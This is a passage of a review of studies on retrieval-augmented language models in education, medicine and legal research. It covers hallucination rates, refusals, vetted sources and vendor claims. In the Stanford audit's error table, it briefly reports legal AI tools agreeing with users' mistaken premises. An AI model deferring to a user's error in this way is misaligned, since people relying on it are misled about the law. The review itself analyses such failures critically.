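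Later evidence on this trade-off is mostly indirect. In Faria and colleagues' study, teachers rated the overall usefulness of questions at 2.00 for plain retrieval and 4.80 for the full system. The full system's questions were also much more grounded, but it had a better search and several other additions, so groundedness may not explain the preference. Teachers may also want exam questions to follow the textbook more closely than explanations for confused students do. A direct test would keep the retrieved text the same and vary only how strictly the model must follow it, as Levonian and colleagues did.

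### Effects on students' quiz scores

Levonian and colleagues did not ask students which answers they preferred, and preferences don't show which answers help students learn. Jayaweera, Huang and Dorr (2026), in *BLADE*, measured students' quiz scores instead. BLADE is an assistant that retrieves passages from university course materials and cites them in its explanations. Eighty-five students on a language-processing course each took three short quizzes, one with BLADE, one with the course materials and one with both.

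Scores did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Many students used no help, including 37 of the 85 when only BLADE was available, which made any effect harder to detect. Students who chose to use both BLADE and the materials averaged 62.1%, compared with 70.3% for those who used only BLADE. Struggling students may have looked for more help, so this difference doesn't show that using both is harmful.

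Course materials were available in some form in every condition, so the experiment tests a way of reaching them. It did not compare BLADE with an assistant that lacked access to the materials, so it can't show whether grounding improved BLADE's answers. Jayaweera and colleagues also did not check how accurate those answers were.

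## Expert-rated studies in medicine

In the experiments with curriculum content, an automatic judge usually did most of the rating, and a few teachers checked a sample. Medical researchers have used specialists as raters on a much larger scale. Their largest study found that ordinary retrieval made answers slightly worse.

### Eighteen experts and 200 questions

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answer 200 questions both with and without 16 retrieved passages in the prompt. Half the questions came from patients on an online consultation platform. The rest were practice questions for the American medical licensing exam, which describe a patient's history and symptoms in detail.

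MedCPT, an embedding model for biomedicine, retrieved the passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls, a medical reference work. It was the most common retriever in the 29 earlier papers the researchers surveyed.

Each question had a reference answer with a list of "must-have" statements, 1,925 in all. Doctors had already identified these statements for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o identified them for the exam questions. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements. The table also shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

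| What the experts judged | Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does this passage support this must-have statement? | 30,800 | 0.76 |
| Does this citation refer to this retrieved passage? | 26,032 | 0.93 |
| Is this statement in the answer true? | 15,970 | 0.51 |
| Does the answer cover this must-have statement? | 7,700 | 0.74 |

Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant (28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam questions). A passage about the right disease counted only if it at least partly supported a must-have statement. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported a third of the must-have statements.

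The models also chose poorly among the retrieved passages. About 3.5 passages per question were relevant, of which GPT-4o cited 1.8 on average, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant passages. In addition, 38% of Llama's references did not come from the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not find 77% of those online, or about 29% of all its references.

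Retrieval lowered every measure of answer quality:

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that are true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers that cover every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

With retrieval, GPT-4o's share of error-free answers fell from 68% to 62%, a difference of 12 answers out of 200. If the two sets of answers were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about nine points either way. It is probably narrower because both sets answer the same questions, but the study is still better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm.

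The effect depended on whether the search had found the necessary information. The next table gives the share of must-have statements that the answers covered without retrieval and with it.

| Must-have statement | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by a passage that the model cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Supported by a passage that the model did not cite | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
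| Not supported by any retrieved passage | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

The top row probably makes retrieval look better than it is, because a model that cites a passage is likely to have used its content. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, and it covers about two thirds of the statements. When the search missed something, Llama often left out information that it had included when answering without retrieval.

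Some of the resulting errors came from unsuitable content. For the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character instead of the plant. A store of vetted medical text would not contain those passages.

Vetting would have helped less with a question about a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL. GPT-4o called the level normal without retrieval, but abnormal when given a passage that put the upper limit at 25. The passage didn't fit the context of the question. To prevent this error, the store would have to record which patients each limit applies to, and the search would have to use that information.

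### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues tested two remedies, one of which was a filter that removes irrelevant passages before they reach the model. Without special training, GPT-4o kept only 32% of the relevant passages. A version of Llama trained on the experts' labels kept 66%, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant.

The other remedy was to rewrite the query. The model first answered the question from memory, and the system then used that answer as the search query. This raised the share of passages classified as relevant by the trained filter from 13% to 32%.

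The researchers tried both remedies on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using one to 32 retrieved passages. The table gives Llama's best result for each method.

| Question set | From memory | Plain retrieval | Retrieval with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU (medical questions) | 73.8% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical questions) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
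| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

Kim and colleagues emphasise the 12-point gain on MedMCQA, but plain retrieval with 32 passages already provided nine of those points. The remedies made the largest difference on MedQA, where plain retrieval did not help. Choosing the best number of passages after seeing the scores makes all the retrieval results look slightly better than they are.

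GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but gained nothing on the three sets where it already scored well. Changing the retriever to BM25 or a newer embedding model gave no consistent improvement. Software scored all these tests, so they don't show whether experts would judge written answers to be more accurate with the remedies.

### Vetted pages and web search

All the retrieval in the expert evaluation drew on the same broad mixture of sources. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) compared different sources. Its chatbots answered cancer questions in Japanese, using GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5. Some drew on the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, which medical professionals write and review. Others drew on the top ten Google results, and a third group had no source.

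The website covered 31 of the 62 questions. The researchers based the other 31 on posts from the public forum Yahoo! Answers, after confirming that the website did not cover them. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained an invented name, false information or a potentially harmful claim without evidence. One chatbot recommended a hospital that doesn't exist, and several named turkey tail as a mushroom that is effective against cancer.

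| Source and model | Covered questions: answered | Covered: hallucinations | Other questions: answered | Other: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted website, GPT-4 | 22 of 31 | 0 | 0 of 31 | 0 |
| Vetted website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

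Nishisako and colleagues report that the odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times as high when chatbots used Google as when they used the vetted website (95% interval 1.2 to 17.5). But the chatbots using the website answered only questions it covered, while those using Google also gave 38 answers on other topics. On the covered questions, there were 2 hallucinations in 52 answers with the website and 5 in 42 with Google, an odds ratio of about 3.4. This difference could easily be due to chance.

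The vetted website had a clearer advantage on topics it didn't cover, because the chatbots using it declined to answer. On these topics, 17 of the 38 answers given with Google (45%) contained a hallucination, compared with 21 of the 62 given without any source (34%). Web search made the models decline more questions, but the answers they did give were no more reliable than those given without a source.

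The test doesn't isolate the effect of content quality, because the chatbots searched the vetted pages by similarity and keyword, while Google ranked the web pages in its own way. Also, one researcher classified all the answers and consulted a more experienced physician only about unclear cases.

### What a refusal costs

GPT-4 declined nine of the 31 questions that the vetted website covered. GPT-3.5 declined only one, but two of its answers contained hallucinations. To compare them, count an answer without a hallucination as 1, a refusal as 0 and a hallucination as −*c*:

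$$\text{GPT-4}=22\qquad\text{GPT-3.5}=28-2c$$

The scores are equal when *c* is 3, so GPT-4 is the better choice if a false answer does more than three times as much harm as a good answer does good. This is easy to believe for cancer treatment. Across all 62 questions, GPT-4 without a source scores 39 − 23*c*, so the version with the vetted website is better whenever *c* is above about 0.74.

A refusal can be useful, although this calculation gives it no value. In 18 of the 116 refusals, the chatbot added something, such as a suggestion to contact a cancer support centre. Developers could write such a message for every topic missing from the store. Nishisako and colleagues also suggest standard replies that explain why evidence is lacking.

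The nine refusals on covered questions are a different problem, because the store contained the information. The researchers think the search may have failed or the website's content may have been badly structured in the database.

### Rewriting a guideline for a language model

Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, tested how much a document's format matters by giving GPT-4 Turbo the European guideline on treating hepatitis C and changing the guideline's format in steps. The system did not split the guideline into chunks.

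Two liver specialists wrote 20 questions. Ten were about the guideline's main text, five about its tables and five about realistic cases, such as choosing a treatment for a patient who takes other drugs. The reported percentages imply five answers to each question. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| What the model received | All answers correct | Main text | Tables | Cases |
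|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 43% | 62% | 28% | 20% |
| The guideline as published | 67% | 86% | 44% | 52% |
| Cleaned text, with table images converted to data files | 78% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Consistent structure, with tables rewritten as lists | 90% | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| Instructions written for this guideline | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 54 example questions and answers | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

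In this study, reformatting alone raised accuracy from 67% to 90%, while the medical content stayed almost the same. Faculty's curriculum project couldn't separate the effects of format and content. Tables account for much of the gain. The step that introduced a consistent structure and turned tables into lists produced 12 more correct answers, nine of them to questions about tables and none to questions about the main text.

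A hospital could therefore gain a lot from converting a guideline's tables and less from restructuring paragraphs that are already clear. The figures are uncertain because they rest on 20 questions the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers also compared each version only with the model that had no guideline, so the smaller improvements between versions may partly reflect chance. Newer models read tables and images much better than GPT-4 Turbo did, which has probably reduced the benefit of converting them.

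Patient records can be restructured in the same way. *PHENO-RAG* describes a system for liver cancer decisions, tested on 489 real clinical notes. On the hardest task, making recommendations for multidisciplinary teams, the open model GPT-OSS 120B matched the reference exactly in 18.2% of cases with only the original notes, and in 66.9% with structured notes, worked examples and retrieved guidelines. Because all three were introduced at once, this comparison doesn't show how much the structured notes contributed.

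### Five newer models and one guideline

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested five newer models on 50 questions, with and without a single expert-written source, the German guideline on mouth cancer. The retrieval system combined keyword and similarity search, reranked the top 20 chunks and passed the best five to the model, which included the right material for 92% of the questions.

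An automatic judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer from the guideline. It scored each answer for accuracy and recorded whether it contained any hallucination.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, no guideline | With retrieval | Gain in accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 0.72 |
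| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 0.30 |

The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, partly because those models had less room to improve, but hallucinations fell sharply for all five models. When DeepSeek received the right section of the guideline directly, without a search, its accuracy was 4.96 and none of its answers contained a hallucination.

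Retrieval also shortened the answers, from 484 words to 264 on average, which leaves less room for errors. If hallucinations had been equally likely in every word, the shorter length would have lowered the overall rate from 42% to about 26%. The observed rate was 4%, so length explains only part of the drop.

Three surgeons also rated the answers, and their scores showed almost the same average gain in accuracy as the automatic judge's (0.61 points, compared with 0.64). The researchers had removed the citations to hide which answers used the guideline, but when they asked the surgeons to guess, 98.5% of the guesses were right. The surgeons may therefore have given higher scores to answers they expected to be better. Vollmer and colleagues point out that the automatic judge could share this bias, since they had checked its scores against the surgeons'.

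The hallucination rates depend heavily on whether the surgeons or the judge rated the answers. In an earlier round, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, whereas the judge later found them in 36%. The surgeons also found more hallucinations in a commercial GPT-5 system with access to the guideline (7.3%) than in three of the four open models without it. The judge's figures are more useful for comparing the same model with and without retrieval than for estimating how often the model misleads a doctor.

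The questions also favoured retrieval, because many were about specific content in this guideline, and 17 required stating the strength of a recommendation or its supporting evidence. A model could answer general questions about current cancer treatment well and still get wrong how one German document graded it. Accuracy here largely means agreement with the guideline, which dates from March 2021.

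These results are very different from those of Kim and colleagues, but so were the conditions. Vollmer and colleagues searched one document that contained the answers and nearly always found the right part. Kim and colleagues searched a much broader collection, and the passages they retrieved supported only a third of the necessary statements. Retrieval seems to help when the store covers the question and the search finds the relevant passage, but neither study shows which matters more.

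### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. *RAG-X* (2026) cites one that found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval on clinical tasks, and Vollmer and colleagues give its 95% interval as 1.19 to 1.53. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without retrieval, an odds ratio of 1.35 gives:

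$$\frac{0.60}{0.40}\times1.35\approx2.03\qquad\text{accuracy}=\frac{2.03}{1+2.03}\approx67\%$$

The interval corresponds to an accuracy between about 64% and 70%. The same odds ratio would raise a model's accuracy from 90% to only about 92%. The estimate compares systems with and without retrieval, so it doesn't measure what expert vetting adds.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* combined 19 results from 15 studies. Models working alone named the right disease first in 35.4% of cases (95% interval 30.6% to 40.4%), while systems with additional help did so in 52.5% (42.0% to 62.9%). The 17-point difference is not an estimate of the effect of retrieval, because the additional help could be retrieval, an agent or further training.

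The results varied widely. Heterogeneity (I²), which estimates the share of variation between results due to real differences rather than chance, was 99.6%. Some of the variation came from the test cases. For each 10% increase in the share of extremely rare diseases, the accuracy of models working alone was 5.8 percentage points lower. The systems with extra help may also have been tested on easier cases, so a direct comparison on the same patients, like the one by Vollmer and colleagues, is better evidence about retrieval.

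### From short answers to longer documents

Most of these studies rated answers of a few hundred words. A patient leaflet or a chapter of teaching material contains many more claims. In Kim and colleagues' study, answers contained about 20 checkable statements on average, and 68% of GPT-4o's answers without retrieval had no factual errors. If errors were equally likely throughout, 0.68<sup>3</sup>, or about 31%, of texts three times as long would have none. Errors tend to cluster in difficult topics, so the true share would probably be higher.

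For longer texts, the search also has to find more material. Each question had about ten must-have statements on average, and sixteen passages supported only a third of them. A leaflet on living with diabetes would have to cover diet, drugs, foot care and much else, and one search on the original request is unlikely to find all of it. A developer could run a separate search for each part, but none of the expert-rated studies here tested this.

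Earlier evidence on whether retrieval makes long clinical answers more complete is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which it did, another in which completeness fell from 3.47 to 3.27 on a five-point scale, and a third in which completeness fell by roughly 5%.

Results are more encouraging when a text has to combine several sources. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 published medical meta-analyses. Models did consistently and significantly better with retrieval than without it, while extra medical training gave only a marginal advantage. This task resembles writing a guideline more than answering a patient's question does, although a conclusion is much shorter than a full document.

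The trade-off between false statements and refusals also changes in longer texts, where a model is more likely to leave out what its sources don't cover than to refuse outright. A patient whose question a chatbot declines knows to look elsewhere, but someone reading a long leaflet may not notice that a warning about a drug is missing. Nugget scoring would detect this omission because it checks for required facts, whereas a count of false claims would not.

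## Audits and records of products in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built the systems themselves and could change one part at a time. Companies rarely let outsiders do this with the products they sell. Outsiders can still enter questions and check the answers, which gives an error rate for the whole product but much weaker evidence about which part caused the errors. Researchers at Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools this way. These tools draw on content that professional editors maintain.

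### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Their databases combine court decisions and statutes with editors' work, such as Westlaw's red flags on cases that are no longer good law. In 2023 and early 2024, both companies launched AI tools that use this material to answer questions. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

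In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools in spring 2024:

- **Lexis+ AI** searches LexisNexis's cases, statutes and commentary.
- **Westlaw AI-Assisted Research** searches Westlaw's cases, statutes and editorial notes.
- **Ask Practical Law AI**, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practical guides by the company's own lawyer-editors, of whom there are more than 650.

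For comparison, they gave the same 202 questions to GPT-4 without any source. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong.

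Legal experts scored every answer by hand. Another labeller independently scored 48 of the answers and chose the same label 85% of the time (a kappa of 0.77). This agreement was much closer than that between TREC's assessors and GPT-4o.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination. They labelled an answer "incomplete" if the tool gave no citation or refused to answer. This test is stricter than a groundedness score like that of RAGAS, because an answer that faithfully repeats a case from the wrong state also fails.

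| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three products did better overall, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it guess more often, and the products may have run on other models or had other safeguards. Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4, so its ten-point advantage comes closest to a like-for-like comparison.

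Ask Practical Law AI had the most tightly curated content but the fewest accurate answers. Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete answers to its narrower range of documents. Its overall hallucination rate was low mainly because it answered so few questions, and nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. By contrast, Nishisako and colleagues' cancer chatbots rarely hallucinated when limited to a vetted website. Legal questions may be harder to answer from general guides, since the reader often has to apply a rule to new facts.

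### Real cases with the wrong claims attached

The tools rarely invented a case. More often they cited a real one and misdescribed it. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money. The court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool described a court as having recognised players' ownership of what they create in the online game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

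Other errors concerned which court has authority over which. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court cannot do. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching cars as current law and cited the case that had overturned it.

Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and named a real case by a different judge. The link to the case worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" by LexisNexis's definition. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this definition by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

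Expert content does not prevent these errors if the model misreads it. The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) lists four errors by Ask Practical Law AI, and in three of them the cited guides had the law right. Asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, the tool answered as if the standard were still in force, although the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2022. All three guides it cited discussed the change, and one mentioned it in the title.

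Labels that apply to a whole document can also fail. Lexis+ AI made the same mistake about abortion law, but it cited a case that no court has overruled. That case describes the old standard, so a filter on overruled cases would have let it through.

Westlaw's red flags on overruled cases may have made some errors harder to find. Its tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after the model wrote the answer and omitted any case with a red flag. The outdated rule would then remain in the answer without the citation that could have exposed it. If they are right, the flags would be more useful for keeping overruled passages out of the prompt.

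### Tracing errors to a cause

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with each answer and infer what had gone wrong. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinations to which each cause contributed, and some hallucinations had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
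| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

When retrieval failed, the tools often found sources that merely sounded similar to the question. For a question on the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", a different legal concept. Another question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved guides on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the issue was negligence. Finding the right source required some legal analysis before the search, much as the BRIGHT questions required reasoning.

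Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate shows that poor retrieval contributed to errors on about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw. Reasoning errors affected about 5% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw. Westlaw's main problem was therefore probably how its model used the documents, and better content or search alone would have left much of that problem unsolved.

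Longer answers explain part of the difference. Westlaw's averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI's rate of 21% for complete answers would rise at Westlaw's length to:

$$1-0.79^{350/219}\approx0.31$$

That accounts for about 10 of the 23 percentage points between them. It can't explain the results for Ask Practical Law AI, whose answers were the shortest, averaging 175 words.

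These causes are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about tax court deadlines, they could not tell whether the passage lacked the necessary information or the model had failed to use it. Only the company could find out, by rerunning the question with a different passage or model.

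### The companies' objections

The first version of the audit, in May 2024, covered Practical Law but not Westlaw's research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law was not meant for research into cases and statutes, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The company had not given the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and it had advertised Practical Law as a source of "legal know-how across all major practice areas". It granted access after the criticism. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

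Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. The tests used hundreds of real customer questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the audit included types of questions that customers rarely ask.

Unusual questions don't seem to explain the result, though the objection is reasonable in principle because an error rate depends on the questions. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, which are probably the least typical, and less accurate on the general and jurisdiction-specific questions that resemble lawyers' daily work. The two accuracy figures may also count refusals differently, but leaving out incomplete answers raises Westlaw's accuracy in the audit only from 42% to 56%, still far below 90%. Thomson Reuters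 has not published its test data, so nobody outside the company can find out why the results differ.

LexisNexis (2024) publicised the comparison, in which its product came first. The company had released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the test, and now explained that it did not promise "perfection", but did promise that all linked citations were free of hallucinations.

The results are now more than two years old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the audit doesn't cover LexisNexis's Protégé or Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel Legal, the companies' newer assistants, both released in 2025. The audit is still good evidence that retrieval from professionally edited databases did not eliminate hallucinations in 2024, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to current products.

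### Later tests

*VLAIR* (2025), by the testing company Vals AI, compared three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who worked without generative AI. It used 200 questions from American law firms, but Vals AI later discarded one question. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT searched the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases.

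The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. On overall scores, which also count clarity, the AI products got between 74% and 78% and the lawyers got 69%. The lawyers' answers were shorter, which may have lowered their marks for completeness.

This suggests that a specialised legal database improves citations more than answers. However, the products may also have used different language models, which could hide a benefit from the database. Each question also came with a hint about where to search, such as "Search federal case law", which made selection easier than in practice. Accuracy is a score with partial marks, so 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers contained a hallucination.

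Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that required combining laws from several jurisdictions, although ChatGPT's did not fall. No participant did well on the one question about all 50 states. Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source, Counsel Stack ran out of time, and ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers with weak sources. Westlaw and LexisNexis, which both advertise special tools for 50-state surveys according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), were not in the test. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so the products in the report may be better than average.

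LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, had about as many hallucinations in their work as those who used no AI. Students who used o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial can't show how much the legal database contributed, because the two tools differ in more than retrieval. It does show that a person with a retrieval tool can work faster without introducing more hallucinations.

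Thomson Reuters has since published some results for CoCounsel Legal in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, by Alexander (2026), a vice president at the company. The test used 50 complex tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. CoCounsel finished each in under eight minutes, and experienced lawyers preferred its work to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of them. These results are impressive, but the announcement gives no hallucination rate, and a memo that lawyers prefer can still contain a false citation. Alexander agrees with the Stanford researchers that a real case cited for the wrong claim can be more dangerous than an invented one, because it is harder to notice.

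### Errors that reached the courts

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described such errors in a brief that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel. The brief quoted three real legal authorities, but none of the quotations was genuine. It also stated that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. The court became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

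The lawyer had worked on the draft for six hours without properly checking the citations. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. The authorities existed, but that did not excuse him. A link checker would have passed all three citations, but a search for the quoted words would have exposed the errors.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a similar case from October 2026, in which someone admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These numbers can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained no mistakes. They are also weak evidence about curated products. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* reports that most of the incidents involved consumer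 chatbots when the worldwide count was just over 400.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes checking whether each source supports its claim for the relevant place, date and court. This would catch the errors in *Farris* and the outdated abortion standard, but it is slow because someone has to read the sources. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without producing hard figures on efficiency, because checking the output took so much work.

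### Aila, Oak's lesson assistant

The evidence on teaching products is mostly from their makers. For Aila, Oak National Academy has at least published a detailed description under the UK government's transparency standard for algorithms. Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)* describes how it worked in December 2024:

1. A teacher enters a subject, key stage (a band of school years) or lesson title. GPT-4o works out the subject and key stage from the title.
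2. Software compares embeddings to find similar lessons in a database drawn from Oak's roughly 10,000 lessons.
3. A reranker from the company Cohere reorders them by how well they match the title and topic.
4. The teacher sees the results and can choose one lesson as a starting point, which Oak calls "content anchoring". The software puts that lesson in the prompt.
5. GPT-4o drafts the new lesson section by section, and the teacher can change each part.

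A separate instance of the language model checks the lesson for harmful content, but not whether its facts are right or suit the year group. It classifies the content as safe, needing guidance or toxic, and the software stops a toxic lesson.

Asking the teacher to choose is a sensible safeguard against using a lesson for the wrong year, as in the fractions example. A teacher would probably notice the mistake, but checking the key stage alone would not reveal it, because Key Stage 2 covers Years 3 to 6.

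Oak states that anchoring improves accuracy. In *Understanding the 'Ai' in Aila*, Searle (2024), a product manager at Oak, writes that retrieval and anchoring "significantly reduce the likelihood of hallucinations". Neither account gives figures. Oak's auto-evaluation study, which compared its lesson judge with teachers on quiz questions, didn't test this claim. Oak could test it by generating the same lessons with and without an anchor and having teachers check the facts.

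Searle also writes that Aila's lessons on topics outside Oak's curriculum will still be "high-quality and pedagogically sound", because the prompt includes Oak's guidance on lesson design. That guidance may well improve a lesson's structure, but it can't supply missing facts about the topic, so the model has to rely on its training for those.

### Oak's curriculum graphs and plugin

Aila's search finds lessons on a similar topic, while Oak's newer knowledge graphs record what pupils should learn first. By June 2026 the graphs covered maths, English, science, history, geography and citizenship, with more subjects in development. According to a conference abstract by Oak National Academy (2026), Oak has begun sharing an early version with AI developers and education companies for testing.

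Roberts expects the graphs to raise the minimum quality of every tool that uses them, but also writes that they "won't guarantee a good lesson" and need to be combined with checks on safety, accuracy and bias. Neither the article nor the abstract reports a test of the same AI tool with and without a graph. The case for the graphs therefore rests on the plausible argument that a tool that can look up prerequisites should make fewer mistakes about the order of topics than one that relies on its training. The size of the improvement depends on how often today's models get the order wrong.

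Teachers can now use Oak National Academy's material inside ChatGPT and Claude through a free plugin, and Oak plans versions for Gemini and Copilot. The plugin covers lessons and units in 17 subjects, along with prior knowledge, common misconceptions and links to the sources. Oak promises in *Bring Oak's curriculum into your AI tools* that everything is "grounded in our national curriculum-aligned resources", but it also says that the AI provider's assistant interprets the request, decides when to use Oak's tools and combines the results into an answer.

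The assistant could therefore answer from memory without consulting Oak, or mix Oak's content with its own. Oak warns that answers can contain mistakes or "combine information in unhelpful ways", and tells teachers to open the linked lesson and check it. A useful audit would record how often the assistant calls Oak's tools, whether it picks the right lesson, and how closely the answer follows that lesson. Without a record of tool calls, reviewers could blame a poor answer on content that the assistant never opened.

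### The Learning Commons graph

In the United States, Learning Commons offers a similar graph. It began as the education work of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, which released the first data in September 2025. The Initiative announced in *Scaling Proven Learning Practices* (2025) that the graph "makes AI-generated content more accurate" but gave no measurements. According to Learning Commons' *News & Updates*, Anthropic now uses the graph in Claude for Teachers, and it is available in ChatGPT for K-12 Teachers.

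When a teacher asks for a lesson plan, Claude is meant to query the graph before writing. Learning Commons explains that the graph can return details of the state standard and specific misconceptions, with a suggested response to each misconception. Claude then writes the plan, a worksheet and a form for recording what pupils do. A second function adapts an existing lesson for pupils below, at and above the expected level. All three groups work towards the same standard, with more support for pupils below the expected level.

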